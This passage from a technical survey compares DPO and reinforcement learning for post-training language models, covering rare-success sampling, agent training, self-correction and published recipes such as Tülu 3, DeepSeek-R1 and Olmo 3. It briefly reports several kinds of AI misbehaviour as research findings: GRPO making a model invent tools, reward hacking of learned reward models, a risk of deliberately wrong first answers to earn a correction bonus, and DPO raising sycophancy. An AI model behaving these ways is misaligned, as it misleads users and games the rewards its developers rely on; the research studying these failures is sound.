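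*Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2024), a survey, nevertheless makes the broader claim, describing PPO as stronger on complex tasks and DPO as the choice when resources are tight. Later work on code has mostly developed the two families separately. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) names two contrastive methods, CodeDPO and Focused-DPO, which build preference pairs from the model's own output without running the code. It also names two reinforcement learning methods that do run the code. StepCoder starts with shorter subtasks so that the model earns a reward more often, and RLEF shows the model its test results over several turns before scoring the final program. A comparison between these two groups could not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the source of the labels. Tests on code that hold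 constant both the labels and how fresh the answers are are hard to find, so the result of Xu and colleagues has been neither confirmed nor overturned.

### When right answers are rare

Part of the difficulty of hard tasks has nothing to do with the choice of loss, because DPO and GRPO both need a mix of right and wrong answers. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that n answers include both kinds is

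1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | 2 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers | 32 answers | Answers needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 32 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 15% | 28% | 161 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 1,609 |

For both contrastive losses and reinforcement learning, drawing more samples is a practical way to get a mix of correct and incorrect answers when the success rate is 5%, but not when it is 0.1%. How the samples are grouped hardly matters. At 5%, sixteen answers drawn as eight separate pairs produce at least one mixed pair 55% of the time, and a single group of sixteen is mixed 56% of the time. PPO's value model supplies a baseline even when every answer fails, but if it correctly predicts failure, the advantages are still close to zero.

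Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, turn the formula into a rule for choosing the group size. They estimate the success rate on the hardest tasks with the untrained model, pick a target chance τ of a mixed group, and sample at least

n = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

answers per task. They treat this as a floor. One reason for caution is that a set of tasks with an average success rate of 5% usually includes some that the model never solves, and then fewer groups are mixed than the formula predicts.

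Groups that do contain a success can give an erratic training signal, because GRPO weights rare outcomes heavily. If only one answer in 32 is right, it gets an advantage of 5.6 and each wrong answer gets −0.18. Pu and colleagues think this explains why earlier researchers found that hard tasks harmed training and removed those tasks.

Even when a correct answer appears in the sample, training may raise its probability only a little. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a 2024 DeepSeek model to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant whose checker accepts only valid proofs. With 32 attempts per theorem, GRPO clearly raised scores from pass@1 through pass@16, but with hundreds of attempts the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original. Among the valid proofs in each group, those that were already probable had usually become more likely by the end of training,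 while the least probable almost never had.

Training has to make rare proofs more likely if the model is to solve more problems with many attempts. Suppose training makes every valid proof 20% more likely. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, pass@1 rises by ten points and pass@512 doesn't visibly change. For a theorem that it proves once in 512 attempts, pass@1 barely changes but pass@512 rises by about seven points.

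He and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for common proofs. The most probable valid proof in a group earns about 0.75 and the least probable about 1. They also found that making two passes over each batch helps, probably because common proofs reach the clip limit first and later updates then act on the rare ones. Over one pass through 9,600 theorems, the number proved in at least one of 32 attempts was:

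| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes over each batch | 8,008 |
| … with the reward for unlikely proofs | 8,065 |

The runs in the last two rows also used a KL penalty five times as strong, so they are best compared with each other, and between them the new reward added 57 theorems. The study by He and colleagues did not test a contrastive loss. DPO would initially give a rare valid proof the same weight as a common one, but GRPO does too, and they suspect that the bias comes from the optimiser rather than the objective.

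### Groups with no right answer

*Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a GRPO run with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which each group had 16 answers. Nearly 45% of groups had no right answer early in the run, and about 35% still had none at the end.

Feng and colleagues wanted to learn from these groups without any outside help. They start from the problem of predicting whether an answer is right. Suppose the ideal policy divides its probability evenly among the right answers, giving each one D. The chance that an answer y is right is then π(y | x)/D, which is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Replacing the ideal policy with the model in training and fitting it to the verifier's marks by maximum likelihood gives a gradient in which each answer's ∇ log π(y | x) has the weight

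right: 1  wrong: −π(y | x) / (D − π(y | x))

Right answers have the same weight as in REINFORCE. Wrong answers receive a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in them, and this penalty still applies when the group contains no right answer.

The practical version, LENS, uses several approximations. It measures confidence by the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, because the full probability of a long answer is close to zero. When every answer in a group is wrong, it sets D to twice the highest confidence in the group. It then divides the penalties by the group size, subtracts their mean, and multiplies the result by 0.25.

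Suppose that eight of 16 wrong answers have a confidence of 0.9 and the other eight 0.6. LENS gives the more confident ones an advantage of −0.004 and the others +0.004, so it makes the less confident mistakes slightly more likely. The aim is to move probability away from the model's most confident mistakes and towards alternatives that may include a right answer. These advantages are tiny compared with those of about 1 in an ordinary mixed group.

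It still seems to help. The table shows results on the MATH test set, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 54.1% | 72.7% |
| | LENS | 56.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 67.1% | 82.7% |
| | LENS | 68.6% | 84.4% |

LENS also changes the penalties in mixed groups, so these gains do not all come from the all-wrong groups, though Feng and colleagues report strong improvements from those alone. The gains were larger on harder problems.

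Other researchers have tried a baseline that stays above zero when the whole group fails, rewards that depend on entropy, and partial credit for correct steps inside a failed answer. Each of these creates a difference between wrong answers, but none gives the model an example of a right one. To get one, the model needs either more attempts or outside help, such as the human solutions that Pang and colleagues added on GSM8K or the repaired attempts in PACE. Outside solutions also have a drawback, as the APPS experiment showed.

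### Agents that act over many turns

An agent takes an action, such as running code or calling a tool, and reads the result before it chooses the next one. An episode can last dozens of turns, and a verifier often marks only the final state. Both families can treat the whole episode τ as one long answer. The results come from the environment, so their probabilities are the same under the trained model and the reference model, and they cancel from the log-ratio:

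log [π(τ) / π_ref(τ)] = Σₜ log [π(aₜ | history) / π_ref(aₜ | history)]

Only the model's own actions aₜ remain. DPO's derivation then still holds exactly if the environment always responds to an action in the same way. If a tool sometimes fails at random, the ideal distribution in the derivation would contain fewer random failures, which the model can't achieve through its choice of actions. REINFORCE doesn't require this condition, because its gradient averages over the environment's responses.

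In 2024, Yifan Song and colleagues applied DPO to whole episodes in a method called Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO). Their agent first imitated expert episodes and then attempted the tasks itself. They paired each failed attempt with a successful expert episode and repeated the cycle with the improved agent. Each pair therefore combined a recent failure by the agent itself with a stored success from another source. Iterative DPO on APPS produced the same kind of pair whenever all five programs failed.

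Most recent work on agents uses online reinforcement learning instead, and Pu and colleagues report one of the strongest results. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday digital tasks by writing and running Python against simulated apps. Other groups had concluded that a reward for final success alone was too weak a signal for small models, and had added step-by-step rewards, expert demonstrations or libraries of skills. Pu and colleagues attribute the problem to small groups of at most eight episodes. They sampled larger groups, kept the hardest tasks, and gave a reward of 1 only if an episode passed every test.

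They also rejected partial credit. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would create differences in reward within a group where every attempt is wrong, but it can favour an approach that passes some tests and can never pass the rest.

Pu and colleagues make one update per batch, train only on the tokens of the agent's own actions, and keep a KL penalty towards the original model. They argue that dropping the penalty works when there are plenty of fresh problems, whereas an interactive environment has a limited set of tasks that training must revisit many times. The agent's attempts can then lose their variety just as the easy tasks stop producing groups with both successes and failures.

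The trained model, Qwen3-14B, completed 86.9% of the tasks in AppWorld's standard test and 67.6% in the harder one. Its score was more than 50 points higher than the untrained model's. It led the public leaderboard in February 2026, though other entries used different models and tools. The agent was allowed more turns and text at test time than in training, so the AppWorld scores do not measure the training alone. The same approach raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real bugs in open-source software. Despite the caveats, these results make it hard to argue that training on long tasks requires assigning credit to individual steps.

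These results do not show that DPO would have done worse. Few studies train the same agent on the same tasks with both episode-level DPO and online RL, and Pu and colleagues did not include a contrastive method. Both methods would also penalise the good actions in a failed episode, as GRPO did in the search agents whose training collapsed.

### DPO as a repair after reinforcement learning

The two methods played different roles in *The Reasoning Trap*, a study of tool use by Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025). It examined tool hallucination, in which a model invents a tool that it doesn't have or misuses an irrelevant one. The benchmark covers 296 tools. For each, the model gets a request that only that tool could fulfill, once with no tools available and once with only an unrelated tool. The right response is to admit that the task can't be done.

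One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks and then with DPO. In some DPO pairs, the necessary tool was missing, and the preferred answer said so. In others, the tool was available, and the preferred answer used it while the rejected one refused.

| Training | Invents or misuses a tool, none available | Same, unrelated tool available | Tool-use reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
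| GRPO, acting without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| GRPO, reasoning before acting | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| … plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| … plus DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

GRPO doubled the model's reward on the task and made it hallucinate tools almost every time. DPO removed a little over 60% of the increase in hallucination and about half of the gain in reward. Yin and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability. But DPO may just have moved the model partway back to where it started, since both measures changed in that direction.

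The harm probably has more to do with what the reward covered than with policy optimisation itself. If every training task has a suitable tool, the model is never rewarded for saying that a tool is missing. GRPO training could also have included prompts with missing tools and rewarded the model for saying so, but Yin and colleagues did not try this. The effect also occurs without RL. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1 invented tools in 74.3% of cases. But GRPO on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also raised the rate of invented tools, so a narrow reward on tool tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

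Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the written reasoning, because the increase was much smaller when the model acted without writing out its reasoning. In that run the model also improved much less at the task, so the smaller increase could be partly because it learned less.

### Choosing between contrastive losses on table questions

The choice of contrastive loss can matter as much as the choice of family. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (Singh, Su and Howard, 2026) trained three models to answer questions that require combining several database tables. GPT-4o wrote correct reasoning for 1,920 questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each solution to contain a plausible error. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

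| Training | Qwen3-14B | Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 25.0% | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| Fine-tuning on correct reasoning | 30.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% |
| DPO | 16.8% | 26.3% | 21.8% |
| CPO | 41.3% | 34.3% | 33.0% |

Using the same pairs and starting from the same fine-tuned models, DPO left two of the three models worse than plain fine-tuning on answers, while CPO improved all three. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work on turning questions into database queries, where DPO also often failed to help.

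CPO drops DPO's reference model and adds a likelihood term, so the experiment changes two things. The likelihood term is probably the cause of the difference in results, given how much it helped DPO in mathematics. Testing DPO with that term would have shown which change was responsible.

The result is also limited as evidence about learning from mistakes because the errors were not the trained model's own, and the preferred and rejected solutions came from different writers. Singh and colleagues found that using two writers worked better than using one, which they attribute to the stronger contrast. That contrast could also be one of style, although the gains in accuracy show that CPO taught the models more than style.

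The gain also varied oddly with the amount of data. On the main benchmark, Qwen3-14B scored 50.0% after CPO on all the pairs but 31.5% with three quarters of them, slightly below its score after fine-tuning on correct reasoning. Such a large jump from the last quarter of the data suggests that results vary considerably between runs. The study did not test reinforcement learning on the same questions.

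### Teaching a model to correct its first attempt

In self-correction, a model must notice a mistake in its own answer without a verifier to point it out. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) studied the simplest case, in which the model answers a problem, reads an instruction to look for errors, and answers again. A verifier grades both attempts, but only during training.

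Before it was trained to self-correct, Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate on MATH when it checked its answers. The researchers first tried fine-tuning it on a fixed set of correction examples built from the original model's answers. STaR kept the episodes in which the model had fixed a wrong answer, while Pair-SFT paired a wrong first answer with a separately sampled right one. They also tried adding episodes in which the first and second answers were both right.

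| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| … with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| … with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe, their RL method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

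Training on stored corrections failed for two reasons. One was that the mistakes in the data differed from the model's own. As Pair-SFT went on, the model got better at correcting the stored first attempts but worse at correcting the ones it now wrote. The same happened in programming. Pair-SFT repaired stored faulty programs almost as well as SCoRe did (59.8% against 60.6%), but on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, its second attempts were worse than its first.

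The other failure was that the model learned not to revise its answer. In the fifth row of the table, it never changed a result.

Fresh answers remove the mismatch, but ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts still led the model to stop revising. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward by correcting mistakes or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it, and the second strategy is easier to learn. SCoRe makes it less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt y₂ and uses a strong KL penalty to hold the first attempt y₁ near the original model:

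maximise E[ r(y₂) ] − β₂ KL( π(y₁ | x) ‖ π_ref(y₁ | x) )

The model therefore keeps making its usual mistakes on the first attempt and has something to correct on the second. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α × (r(y₂) − r(y₁)). With α = 2, an episode that goes from wrong to right earns 3 in total, one that is right both times earns 2, and one that goes from right to wrong earns −1.

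First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without this bonus, so there is no sign that the bonus taught the model to start with a wrong answer and then correct it. That was a risk because a corrected mistake earns more reward than two right answers.

After training with SCoRe, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 52.4% of HumanEval problems on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. On MATH, the change in accuracy between attempts was 15.6 points better than before SCoRe training, but 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems the model corrected rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, although it also had fewer wrong answers to correct.

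Removing parts of the method on MATH showed that each one contributed:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| RL on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| STaR instead of REINFORCE in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% |

These comparisons support training on fresh answers with a reward designed for correction. They don't compare RL with DPO, because Kumar and colleagues did not test a contrastive loss. For DPO, a developer could pair a right and a wrong second attempt that follow the same first attempt, and draw new first attempts from the current model to avoid the mismatch. This would produce pairs only where the model sometimes corrects itself, so rare success would again limit training.

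GRPO can strengthen self-correction only if the model already produces some corrections. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on Korean mathematics, then gave them problems they had initially failed, together with their own wrong solutions. Llama-3.1-8B corrected itself in only 4% of cases on GSM8K and 6% on MATH. The rates rose to 60% and 71% when the researchers first fine-tuned about 100 neurons that matter for Korean input, using solutions that contain corrections and move from English into Korean, and then applied the same RL.

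Kim and colleagues also tried DPO as the preparation, but it barely improved self-correction. Before any RL, the Llama model scored 34.7% on their correction test without preparation, 35.2% after DPO and 43.2% after the neuron tuning. However, their DPO pairs preferred a solution with a corrected mistake over an ordinary correct solution, so the rejected answer was also right. The model therefore learned to prefer a style of answer and saw no wrong results to avoid.

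## How developers use the two methods together

Researchers usually compare DPO and reinforcement learning as alternatives, but several developers of open models run both on the same model, one after the other. Four published recipes, in order of date:

| Model | Order of training | Source of the preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Fine-tuning and DPO, six rounds | Recent Llama models, ranked by people |
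| Tülu 3 (2024) | Fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR with PPO | Many models, including the one in training, ranked by GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Fine-tuning, GRPO, fine-tuning, GRPO | Answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, which train a reward model |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR with a GRPO variant | Mostly a strong model's answer over a weak model's |

### DPO where no program can mark the answer

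Meta used reinforcement learning for the chat versions of its earlier models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the first versions used only rejection sampling, and later ones added PPO. Meta replaced PPO with DPO in the next generation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that DPO took less compute with large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, but the paper gives no scores for this comparison.

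In each of six rounds, people compared answers from two recent models. A reward model trained on these comparisons selected the best of 10 to 30 new samples for each prompt. Developers fine-tuned the model on the selected samples, then used DPO to train it on the latest comparisons. The pairs therefore stayed fairly close to what the current model would write, as in iterative DPO. About 82% of the comparisons concerned general English and 13% concerned coding, reasoning or tools, so a program could have graded few of them.

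To keep training stable, Meta added Pang and colleagues' likelihood term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, and left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. The preferred and rejected answers both contain those tokens, so the DPO loss would otherwise raise and lower their probability at the same time. Meta suspected that this conflict made models repeat their endings or stop abruptly.

Meta handled mistakes in code differently. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own solutions did not help, so Meta ran the solutions through automatic checks and tests, showed the model any errors, and kept the dialogues that ended in a working program. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Meta fine-tuned the model on these dialogues, so it learned from its mistakes by imitating the corrections.

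### Adding a stage with a verifier

The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 3 models on Llama 3.1, using DPO for general preferences and PPO for tasks whose answers a program can check (*Tulu 3*, 2024). The team chose DPO for preferences partly because it needed less computing time. Training PPO against a reward model fitted to the same preferences took 28 hours on two machines, 14 times the machine time of DPO, which took 4 hours on one. PPO's average score was also slightly lower than DPO's, although the team had not tuned the reward model and thought that PPO could do better.

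DPO did not work in every form either. In an early test, plain DPO scored 55.2, just below the starting model's 55.7. A version that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length scored 57.3, and the team adopted it.

To make the pairs, the developers had four models answer each prompt and GPT-4o rate the answers. The best answer became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs, including a subset of 19,444 in which one of the two answers came from the model being trained. Including such pairs gave better results than using only other models' answers.

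Each cell below gives the score after fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR. The average for the largest model covers fewer benchmarks.

| Tülu 3 | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 / 64.7 / 65.1 | 76.2 / 84.3 / 87.6 | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 |
| 70B | 72.6 / 76.2 / 76.2 | 91.1 / 93.5 / 93.5 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 82.1 / 82.6 / 83.2 |
| 405B | 77.5 / 79.6 / 80.7 | 93.6 / 94.2 / 95.5 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 | 82.4 / 85.0 / 86.0 |

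DPO produced most of the average gain at every model size. But RLVR trained on only about 30,000 prompts, drawn from GSM8K, MATH and checkable instructions, so an average that includes many other skills understates its effect. At 405 billion parameters, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR raised it by 7.4. The smallest model's gains on MATH and IFEval are slightly overstated, because the team used those two scores to choose that model's final checkpoint.

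The team also tried online DPO, which brought little or no gain. The institute kept the same three stages for its next models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that RLVR again improved results at both sizes.

### Large-scale GRPO without DPO

Two months after Tülu 3, DeepSeek published a recipe with far more reinforcement learning and no DPO stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly after pretraining. DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. The model earned rewards only for correct results and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates using about 5.3 million answers.

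No stage of Tülu 3 brought a gain comparable to R1-Zero's, but the two recipes also differed in the base model, the problems and the amount of sampling. Answers could be up to 65,536 tokens long in R1-Zero, but only 2,048 in Tülu 3's RLVR.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began training the full R1 model by fine-tuning it on a few thousand readable examples, then ran GRPO on reasoning tasks. It then fine-tuned the model again, on about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and ran a second GRPO stage that also covered general requests.

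DeepSeek collected about 66,000 preference pairs but used them to train a reward model that scored new answers during GRPO. To limit reward hacking, it used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 updates. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

R1's training was also not strictly online. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them across 16 updates, so the last update used answers from a model 15 updates old. In R1's first GRPO stage, DeepSeek set the clip range ε to 10, where 0.2 is common, because a small value cut off the gradient for many tokens. With ε = 10, the lower limit on the probability ratio is negative, so clipping never stops training from lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer.

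### Contrasting a strong model with a weak one

The Allen Institute used DPO to improve Olmo 3's reasoning because imitation had stopped working. The team had already fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on long solutions from other models. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, lowered the average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Using the same answers instead as the preferred half of DPO pairs, with answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half, raised the average to 72.9.

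*Olmo 3* calls this delta learning. The idea is that the model can learn from the difference between the two answers in a pair, even if the better answer is no longer worth imitating. No verifier checks these pairs, and neither answer comes from the model being trained. Olmo 3's DPO stage is therefore evidence for contrastive losses but not for training a model on its own mistakes.

DPO worked here on answers that Olmo 3 had not written itself, although it had failed badly on stored programs in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. One likely reason is that much of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came from QwQ-32B, a related Alibaba model, so the preferred answers probably resembled what Olmo 3 would write. The team also limited the training to one pass and tuned the number of pairs. In tests on Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, scores for chat and logic puzzles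 stopped improving or fell beyond about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

For Instruct, the team first updated its older method, in which a GPT model ranks answers from a pool of models. The new pairs worked no better than the old data, probably because nearly every model in the pool now wrote good answers. The average rose from 55.4 to 57.4 when the team made sure to include weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. It rose to 60.4 when the team combined these pairs with the strong-against-weak ones.

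Training on the pairs also made the model more sycophantic, which the team did not intend. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter model sycophantically agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training on only the strong-against-weak pairs raised the rate more than training on only the GPT-ranked pairs.

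The next table gives Olmo 3's scores after fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench tests how well the model follows precise instructions of kinds it did not see in training.

| Olmo 3 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 57.6 / 62.7 / 64.6 | 67.8 / 75.1 / 75.2 | 30.0 / 28.3 / 41.6 | 43.9 / 50.6 / 52.1 |
| Think 32B | 66.2 / 70.7 / 72.5 | 75.8 / 81.9 / 83.5 | 37.0 / 34.4 / 47.6 | 69.1 / 78.6 / 74.2 |
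| Instruct 7B | 7.2 / 20.4 / 32.5 | 20.0 / 18.8 / 29.5 | 27.4 / 29.3 / 32.3 | 21.8 / 43.3 / 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B | 8.2 / 23.3 / 57.9 | 35.4 / 49.6 / 54.7 | 29.7 / 36.3 / 39.7 | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 |

In the Think models, which reason at length, DPO produced most of the gain in mathematics and code, and RLVR produced all of the gain in following instructions. In the larger Instruct model, RLVR raised the AIME score by more than twice as much as DPO did. However, RLVR lowered the AlpacaEval score in three of the four models.

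### Starting reinforcement learning from a DPO checkpoint

To see whether RLVR would have reached the same place without DPO, the Olmo team ran 1,000 updates of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, once from the fine-tuned checkpoint and once from the DPO one:

| | Fine-tuning only | With DPO | With RLVR | With DPO, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
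| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average and RLVR alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, close to the sum, so on average the methods complement each other. On AIME, however, either method alone added about 5 points and both together added 6.6, so their gains mostly overlap. Only RLVR improved the IFEval score. On LiveCodeBench, DPO alone scored highest, and running RLVR after it lowered the score by 1.7 points. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, so differences of a point or less mean little.

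The team concluded that DPO is the better starting point for RLVR. That holds for this recipe, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the DPO checkpoint had also learned from contrasts between two outside models. The RLVR runs were also short. When the team extended the 32-billion-parameter model's RLVR from 750 to 2,300 updates, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, and performance had not fully levelled off. A longer run from the fine-tuned checkpoint might close part of the gap. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, the run from that checkpoint caught up with the DPO run on one mathematics benchmark and came close on AIME, but stayed behind on AlpacaEval.

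The Tülu team had run a smaller test of the same kind on GSM8K. PPO reached the same training reward from either checkpoint, but it had to move further from the starting model when it began with the fine-tuned one. Stronger starting models usually scored better on the test problems.

Olmo 3's DPO checkpoint had lower entropy than the fine-tuned one, but its pass@k on AIME was higher at every k shown, up to 32. Low entropy alone is therefore a poor reason to think that DPO leaves too little variety for RLVR, or to avoid using DPO first.

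The DPO checkpoint with the best scores was not always the best starting point for RLVR. For Instruct, the team limited the length difference between the answers in each chat pair to 100 tokens. This made the model more concise and lowered its mathematics scores, but the concise model did better after RLVR. The team suspects that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during RLVR of the 7-billion-parameter model.

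DPO can also come after reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model from Switzerland, as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Yin and colleagues also put DPO after GRPO, to reduce how often the model invents tools. None of the experiments above runs the same two stages in both orders, so the only evidence for putting DPO first is that it works better than leaving DPO out.

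### What a recipe cannot show

Developers change whatever improves the model, so comparing successive recipes rarely shows the effect of the training method alone. Between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the Allen Institute changed the base model, the source of the preference pairs, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the tasks with rewards and the length of the answers. It is therefore hard to tell from Olmo 3's higher scores which of these changes mattered.

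The gain from a training stage also depends on how much effort developers put into it and which stages came before. The Olmo team tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and kept the best checkpoint, but said it could not test the full range of choices for reinforcement learning because the runs were long and expensive. Meta's preference for DPO over PPO in 2024 likewise reflects the tasks and tools it had then.

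Published recipes are also a selective sample. In November 2024, the Tülu team noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. The companies with the strongest closed models disclose little about post-training, so outsiders cannot tell how much either kind of loss contributed to those models.
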